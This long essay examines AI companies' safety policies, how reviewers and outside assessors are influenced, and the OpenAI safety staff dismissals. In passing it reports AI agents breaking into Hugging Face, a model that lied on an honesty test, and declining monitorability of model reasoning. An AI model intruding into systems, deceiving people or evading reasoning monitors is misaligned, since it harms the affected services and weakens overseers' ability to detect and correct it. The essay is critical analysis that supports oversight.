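Some of the changes in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy plainly made sense. It replaced fixed tests with a requirement for a positive argument that a model was far from a threshold, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed. But it also turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently into only a prompt for further study, because Anthropic no longer thought this ability required stronger safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had learned more about the danger or had become more willing to accept it.

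The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to judge because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. The earlier rules had explicitly excused the company only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excused it from stopping any sophisticated insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that they were more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees could carry out such a theft.

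That argument is about danger and may well be right. But if it was right in May, it was probably right in January too, and Anthropic made the change only when it was about to have to meet the standard. The company was more cautious that month in applying the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, which it did because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. It rightly kept the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, but it narrowed what the security had to achieve.

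### Two reasons for dropping the pause

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now lists the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. Anthropic moved protection against theft by the most capable states to these recommendations.

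Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

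The other reason concerns honesty. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. In the incentive model described earlier, such a rule makes *D*, the stake in hiding a finding, very large. A reviewer may be able to report a crossing that costs the company $10 million in extra safeguards, but if it would set development back a year, almost everybody in the company has a reason to hope that the reviewer is wrong.

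Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had earlier helped develop the idea of such policies, wrote that there had been "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. He felt similar pressure to declare that the company's safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he wished the pressure weren't there.

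Karnofsky's account is some of the best available evidence that a threshold can distort the review meant to apply it, because he was describing his own work at a company he was defending. His claim that the judgments stayed reasonable is weaker evidence, because NASA's managers also sincerely believed that schedule pressure had not affected their judgment.

Karnofsky also argued that the old policy had assumed there would be a clear moment at which a model became dangerous. In practice, a company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. More than nine months after Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a large randomised trial. A company that paused without such evidence might persuade nobody and fall behind. This is a serious objection to unilateral pauses,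 but the burden of proof also matters a great deal, because a company that must first convince its rivals of the danger may never pause.

### The charge of broken promises

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Some people chose jobs or decided whether to support Anthropic based partly on such assurances.

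Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and that he had never expected companies to pause voluntarily for long. He had hoped their policies would lead to regulation. He thinks binding commitments are risky because nobody can predict well enough what the right action will be. He had privately written down circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be a good idea, but didn't trust anyone to turn them into a rule. He also said he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what.

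Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the critics' case depends on how people reasonably understood it. Hubinger answered that he had said where the lines were and had not promised that they would never move. This is a fair reading of his words, but a line gives outsiders little protection if the company can move it whenever it gets close to crossing it. Anthropic also benefited from the impression that the lines were firm.

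The two sides partly agree. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz preferred an open change to a quiet one just before a release. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more positively. They thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour, and they valued the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only employees use. They still worried that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

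California law did not prevent the change either. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with it. The detailed policy remained voluntary, so the company could remove the pause without breaking the law.

### Clauses that depend on a rival

Several companies have included a clause in their safety policies that lets them lower their safeguards, without rewriting the policy, if a competitor behaves badly.

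Anthropic's clause has broadened with each major version. In 2023, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Since 2026 Anthropic has instead started with a lower level of safeguards, and promises to delay for stronger ones only if it has a significant lead or its competitors have strong safeguards.

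In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that says it may reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with a high or critical level of dangerous ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta did not need a separate clause, because the test in its 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already offered the same help, that alone could keep Meta's model from meeting that description.

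These clauses have a sensible purpose. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to carry out an attack, a company achieves little by blocking the same explanation in its own product. The argument is much weaker if the company's model is more capable than the rival's, or if the danger is that the company will lose control of its own system. In those cases, the company's safeguards still prevent harm that the rival's model would not have caused.

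The clauses also tie each company's standard to its least careful competitor. Under OpenAI's rule, a rival with very weak safeguards sets the new minimum, and OpenAI only has to stay above it. Other companies can then make the same comparison. Suppose one careless developer adds 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, and five others each add two points by relaxing their safeguards. Each of the five could plausibly call its own contribution small, but together they would add as much risk as the careless developer.

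OpenAI's requirements for confirmation and a public announcement make the clause harder to abuse. But OpenAI can seldom inspect a rival's safeguards, and it decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. Anthropic's 2026 version does not require proof that a rival is reckless, but only because it makes the lower standard the normal one. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first, unless it has assurances that others will hold back.

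### Reading a threshold narrowly

A company can also keep a threshold and decide that it doesn't apply. Gallagher describes several cases, drawing on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit. One result so close to the limit proves little, but it would be worth checking whether the model was as honest on tests that xAI had not made a condition of release.

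OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was its first model to reach the "High" level in cybersecurity. Critics argued that this level also required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Because OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability, this condition in practice put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted the safeguards.

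Google promised new tests whenever an update brought a material improvement. In February 2026 it released a new version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model it supposedly ran on. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then added that Google had done further tests and found the system safe to launch. If Google did run those tests, the public had no way to check them. A week later, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it.

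### Thresholds that companies did declare

In September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, its highest level, which shows that companies do not always adjust their standards to avoid burdensome findings. Under the 2025 framework, a model reached this level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework required safeguards during development as well as at release.

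The designation is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, since an easier finding of "High" would have brought fewer obligations. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the finding restricted OpenAI. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But OpenAI would write that specification itself, so it could decide how demanding to make the condition for resuming.

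Anthropic took longer to make its declaration and changed the definition in the meantime. In February 2026, its AI research threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Since July, it has applied if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. For the second condition, the pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must also seem likely to increase further.

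Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline in which computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace, because research also depends on other things.

The new baseline can make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose, hypothetically, that models gained 10 points a year on some index from 2018 to 2024, and then 15 a year over several generations for reasons unrelated to AI. The February definition would apply at 20 points a year, but the July definition only at 30. The threshold also would not apply if AI were doing much of the research but other causes slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic argues that the danger lies in progress that keeps accelerating, which would not be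 happening in that case. However, the words "or expect" allow Anthropic to declare that the threshold has been reached before the acceleration appears in any released model.

The July version took effect on the 8th. Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described its models as of 15 July, so the company applied a week-old definition to its most important question. The report listed the new definition among its changes, and nobody has shown that Anthropic wrote the definition to avoid a finding.

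In that report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

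In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this. In a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

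By October, the evidence was closer to the threshold but still inconclusive. In its main analysis of benchmark scores, METR estimated that the recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, so the figure is not a direct test of Anthropic's threshold. But a reviewer required to prove either that the pace had doubled or that it hadn't could not have done so. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in that assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project and was giving a personal opinion.

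Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compared successive versions of its prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

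These statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the expected pace of research. Anthropic deserves some credit for not waiting until the evidence was beyond doubt. The prospectus may have helped, since a company can face lawsuits for playing down a serious risk to investors, so its lawyers had reason to want the finding disclosed. But Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision, so outsiders can't check whether it would have reached the same conclusion in August.

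As Karnofsky's argument predicts, Anthropic made the declaration after removing the automatic pause. Critics can cite the same sequence to argue that the company admitted crossing the threshold only once doing so no longer triggered a pause. The plan attached to the threshold calls for more security research, fuller records of AI development and closer study of the models' behaviour, but not for a delay. Anthropic did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei (2026) announced later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

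One part of the policy could still require Anthropic to stop. If the company has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and it will often know little about its rivals' unreleased models.

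## How careers, pay and shared outlook influence reviewers

Most of the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that built it. A reviewer who approves a model despite a worrying test result may be afraid of losing her job, or may own shares that would fall if the launch slipped. She may also have worked beside the engineers for so long that she sincerely reads the result as they do. Her report would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Job protection would help a reviewer who fears being fired, but not one who agrees with the engineers.

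### Jobs and shares

Fear of dismissal can influence reviewers even when nobody threatens them and the company rarely dismisses anyone, because they notice what happens to colleagues who object. Some Boeing employees who checked designs for the government were similarly afraid to report pressure from the company.

AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares, which typically become theirs over several years. Suppose a reviewer at a company worth $500 billion has been promised $2 million in shares and would lose them all if she left now. If her objection delayed a launch and cost the company $40 million, or 0.008% of its value, her shares would lose about $160. But if objecting also raised her chance of dismissal by two percentage points, her expected loss from dismissal would be $40,000, 250 times as much. For an ordinary launch, then, shares matter mainly because they make dismissal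 more expensive.

The direct loss becomes serious when a finding could affect the whole company. If a long pause would take 20% off the share price, the same reviewer would lose $400,000 even if their job were secure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and employees have more reason than usual to worry about the share price before such a sale. Owning shares gives a reviewer some reason for caution, since a disaster could ruin the company, but no reason to care about harm that would fall only on outsiders.

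In practice, money is hard to separate from other motives. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for his return. They had a financial reason to sign, because a planned sale of employees' shares was at risk. But many were also loyal to Altman or to each other, and many thought the directors had made a serious mistake and failed to explain it.

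### How regulators come to share an industry's outlook

James Kwak, a law professor, studied the American bank regulators who loosened many rules before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Some hoped for jobs in banking, but many seem to have sincerely believed that freer markets would help the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asks why they found this so convincing when others disputed it at the time. His answer is cultural capture, in which an industry influences regulators through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world". He describes three ways this happens.

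The first is identity. People trust members of their own group more than outsiders, even when the group is arbitrary. In an experiment Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than other trainees. Bank regulators could come to feel that they belonged with the bankers. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone who worked for the institution's regulator, thinking that person was one of the visitors. The regulator's employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

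Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, found a similar attitude in the investigation of Goldman Sachs by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets. James Kidney, a lawyer there, wanted to pursue senior Goldman executives, but colleagues opposed him. Kidney had warned them against adopting the thinking of the people they were investigating. In an email that Kwak highlights, the head of the investigating team described defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak says he can't judge whether the commission would have won the broader case, so the email is better evidence of sympathy than of a wrong decision.

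Status also affects whom people believe. Experimenters once labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and some of the theories that favoured them came from Nobel laureates. A regulator who couldn't follow the maths in a bank's new risk model had to choose between an old rule that everybody knew was crude and a method that famous economists supported. A safety reviewer may be in a similar position when one of the most admired researchers in the field says that a test result is harmless.

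Relationships can influence people who want nothing except to get along with others. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers whose speed depended on how fast the colleagues who could see them from behind worked, but only if they often shared shifts. He also quotes a blogger who attended a meeting with US Treasury officials and received no material benefit except cookies. The blogger left with more sympathy for the officials and concluded, "I have been corrupted, a little." A reviewer who blocks a launch may have to eat lunch the next day with the engineers who worked on it.

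Kwak concedes that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, because officials always have other plausible reasons for what they believe. The financial crisis also didn't prove that the regulators had decided badly, since a reasonable gamble can fail. He expects cultural capture to matter most when regulators resemble the industry's staff and know them socially, the industry has high status and an attractive social purpose, and the questions are too technical to settle easily. AI companies fit this description closely. Reviewers and engineers often have the same training, work in the same building and believe in the same mission.

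Kwak gives the US Environmental Protection Agency as a counterexample. It attracts people who already want to protect the environment, and how they see their job helps them resist industry. Many AI safety researchers likewise took their jobs because they were worried about AI. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the July 2026 open letter asking for government help to pace AI development. So an AI company's culture doesn't always favour launching.

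A reviewer can care deeply about safety and still believe that the world is safer if her company stays ahead. She then sees a launch that keeps it ahead as a safety measure. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument may be right, but a reviewer who accepts it will need stronger evidence of danger before she tries to stop a release.

Cultural capture also weakens one of the remedies in the incentive model, a higher reward *w* for honest reporting. A reviewer who sincerely thinks a finding is unimportant isn't concealing anything, so the reward may not change her report. Kwak points out that a regulator who believes in an industry's ideas is much harder to move than one who sided with it for money and would accept a better offer.

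### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Reviewers who keep their own outlook may still have little influence. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours of talks, conferences and online seminars that the researchers attended in 2022. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, where their job was to get product teams to take account of matters such as fairness, privacy and security. The other four worked in machine learning without that focus.

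Product teams were mostly friendly, and one interviewee, whom the researchers call Kate, described colleagues who were happy to help and take part. But she and others struggled to get their recommendations carried out because senior leaders had not given them enough authority or resources. Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, a gap between a company's stated policy, what its staff do, and what the policy achieves.

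Power at these companies centred on product launches, and work that might delay a launch risked being left undone. The companies also rewarded employees based on metrics tied to the financial gains from frequent new products. A product manager can report that a new feature brought in a million users, but a colleague who removed a harmful feature before launch has no similar number to show. Even a fair manager who uses such metrics will therefore tend to promote the product manager.

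Staff without formal authority had to rely on persuasion, and frequent reorganisations made this harder. To persuade a team, they needed to know how its product worked and whom to ask about it, and they lost both the knowledge and the contacts when the company moved teams. This reliance on contacts complicates Kwak's account, because the friendships that can soften a reviewer's judgment may also be her only means of influence. Keeping reviewers away from engineers would protect the reviewers' independence but make it harder for them to learn about problems early.

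Individuals had to take on the risk of raising concerns themselves because the company's structure gave them so little support. Ali and colleagues found that this was especially damaging for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom the field aims to protect.

The study explains these problems better than it shows how common they are. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually secure in their jobs. Their companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. The study also came out before Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reviewers of frontier models can now cite written thresholds, which many of the interviewees probably lacked.

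Reorganisation has remained a problem for safety staff, at least at OpenAI. In July 2024 the company moved Aleksander Mądry from head of its preparedness team to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and left the role the following spring, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI announced neither change publicly at the time. A new head needs time to build the working relationships that make it possible to challenge a launch, even if the company had ordinary reasons for the change and the successor is equally good.

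### Risk officers at American banks

If reviewers fail partly because they lack standing, giving them more standing should reduce the risks their companies take. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli looked for this effect in 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the American banking system at the end of 2007.

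For each company and year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of how strong and independent its risk management was. Four of its six parts concern the chief risk officer:

- whether the company had one
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay

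The other two parts record whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

They measured a company's risk by how far its shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. This figure averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls in 2007 and 2008, with each increase of one standard deviation in the index going with falls about 11% smaller. These companies also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period, the same increase went with falls 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the statistical model.

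Appointing a chief risk officer was not enough to keep a bank safe. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, when many were in serious trouble. Appointing a head of safety is likewise only a first step for an AI company. The person's rank and pay, and the attention that directors give to the work, may matter more.

The pay measure is weak because it relies heavily on an assumption. Companies had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in 20.5% of the yearly observations. For most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth person on the list. They argue that this makes the true effect harder to detect, since many risk officers probably earned much less. Still, the study supports a claim about risk officers' general standing better than one about their pay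 alone.

The larger doubt is whether powerful risk officers make banks safer, since a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans. The result held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. But a bank that has just had a scare may strengthen its controls and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli think that stronger controls and changing attitudes to risk are both important in practice and very difficult to separate, although further tests suggested that changing attitudes could not account for the whole result.

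They also found that culture was slow to change. Banks whose shares fell most during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years, and did not strengthen it more than the others did. A company that has suffered a serious accident will not necessarily give its reviewers more power.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

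A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another internal council. They also posted short accounts of what the company had told them. The table combines these sources. "Monitorability" here means how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

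| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports being given | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied monitorability and why it had fallen in the Astra models; technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. |
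| Wang | Co-led the programme on safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |
| Balesni | Tested whether models pursue unintended goals; worked on an agreement between companies to preserve monitorability | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak of company secrets | He shared no company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed. |

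The three denied leaking information for a 1 September article in *The Information* about a technique that could make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but nobody at the company had asked them about it. They urged OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company as it had promised, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

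OpenAI rejected the three researchers' account of why it fired them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared with NPR an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

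OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled, who received it or when. METR could describe what Korbak told it, but declined to comment on the dismissals. Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the relevant rules and the dates they took effect, which need not reveal any technical secrets.

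Both accounts are plausible. A company needs to protect its secrets, and employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit may prevent it from explaining a dismissal publicly. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen, though she blames the company for not removing her access. But two of the three had helped investigate an embarrassing failure, and OpenAI has not publicly given a specific example of what they did wrong. The public record does not show whether OpenAI dismissed them for mishandling information, for their safety work, or for both.

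The dismissals can frighten other employees whatever the motive was. Suppose the reviewer with $2 million in shares wants to warn METR about a problem, and thinks there is a 5% chance she would lose her job for it. Her expected loss would be $100,000, while most of the benefit would go to other people. If OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, explaining exactly what was and wasn't allowed would reassure her. Until it does, a careful employee may avoid even conversations that OpenAI wants her to have.

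### Why resignations are weak evidence

Employees who resign can usually speak more freely than those who stay, unless they have signed an agreement not to. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

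Employees still had to keep the company's secrets. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. This could mean that the agreements kept them from saying more or that they had little more to report. California has since given some safety staff legal protection when they report serious dangers.

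The best-known resignations also provide little evidence about particular safety reviews. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). This complaint from a senior insider was specific and could be checked against the company's records. But Leike's team researched future systems, so its lack of resources is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI decided on releases.

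Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. MPR News reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. The posts warned mainly about the race as a whole and did not identify a release that Anthropic had approved against its reviewers' advice.

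People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of their colleagues. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving OpenAI's safety teams, though he suspected that many shared his worries. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right or that most of those who stayed would agree.

Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety staff think its reviews have stopped working, and the other 80 are satisfied. Ten of the critics then leave, along with four of the satisfied staff. Critics make up 71% of the 14 who left, so a journalist who interviews only former staff will greatly overestimate how unhappy the original 100 were. But only 12% of the 86 who remain are critics, so a survey of current staff will underestimate it.

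The departures can also weaken the next review. If the company picks five reviewers at random from the original 100, the panel has a 68% chance of including at least one critic. After the departures, the chance falls to 47%. More panels will then agree from the start, even though nobody has threatened a reviewer or changed anyone's mind. New hires could reverse this, but only if the company is willing to choose people who are likely to disagree with it.

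## Outside assessors and the companies that choose them

A company can bring in outsiders to find what its own reviewers miss or are afraid to report. An outside assessor owns no shares in the company and doesn't depend on the company's chief executive for promotion. But the company usually chooses the assessor, may pay for the work, decides what the assessor can see, and reads the report before the public does. Each of these arrangements can bias the published result, even if the assessor is honest.

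A company that chooses which assessor's report to publish can get a clean report on a dangerous model by luck, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If the company hires three who work independently and publishes only the most favourable report, its chance of getting a clean one rises from 20% to 49%. Over the years, the company can also learn which assessors tend to find less and hire them again.

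Assessors paid by the company they review have a reason to find fewer problems, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else. Even without that incentive, an assessor who sees only the records of a model's routine work can miss problems that appear elsewhere and truthfully report no sign of trouble.

A company that controls publication can mislead readers using only true statements. Suppose an assessor makes ten findings, six worrying and four reassuring, and the company removes five as confidential. If it chooses those five without regard to whether they are worrying, readers will see about three worrying findings and two reassuring ones. If it removes only worrying findings, readers will see one worrying finding and four reassuring ones.

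### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how outside assessors are chosen and paid comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

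Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the others under the existing rules. The new system had four parts:

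- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

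The researchers also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the re-check readings. The auditors had reported 7% of factories as over the limit, but 59% were over it in the re-checks.

The re-checks did not cluster just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if factories were cleaning their smoke only as much as the law requires. The re-checks also showed more very clean factories than the audits had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring anything. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

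The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at factories that had not hired it. The improvement therefore did not depend on more honest firms joining the new system, and firms that had understated pollution could report accurately under different incentives.

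Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor could have earned more by taking the higher fee and still inventing the numbers. But an auditor who invented numbers on ten visits, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, would have had an 89% chance of being re-checked at least once. Re-checks alone might also have failed, because a firm that depends on factories for its next job still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

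The effect on reporting is more likely than the effect on pollution to carry over to AI companies. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of these factories in the year before the trial, so their owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. An AI company faces no comparable penalty when an outside assessor criticises it. Repeating an assessment of a model is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions twice, because a second team might reasonably choose different tests and reach a different judgment.

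### More assessors to choose from

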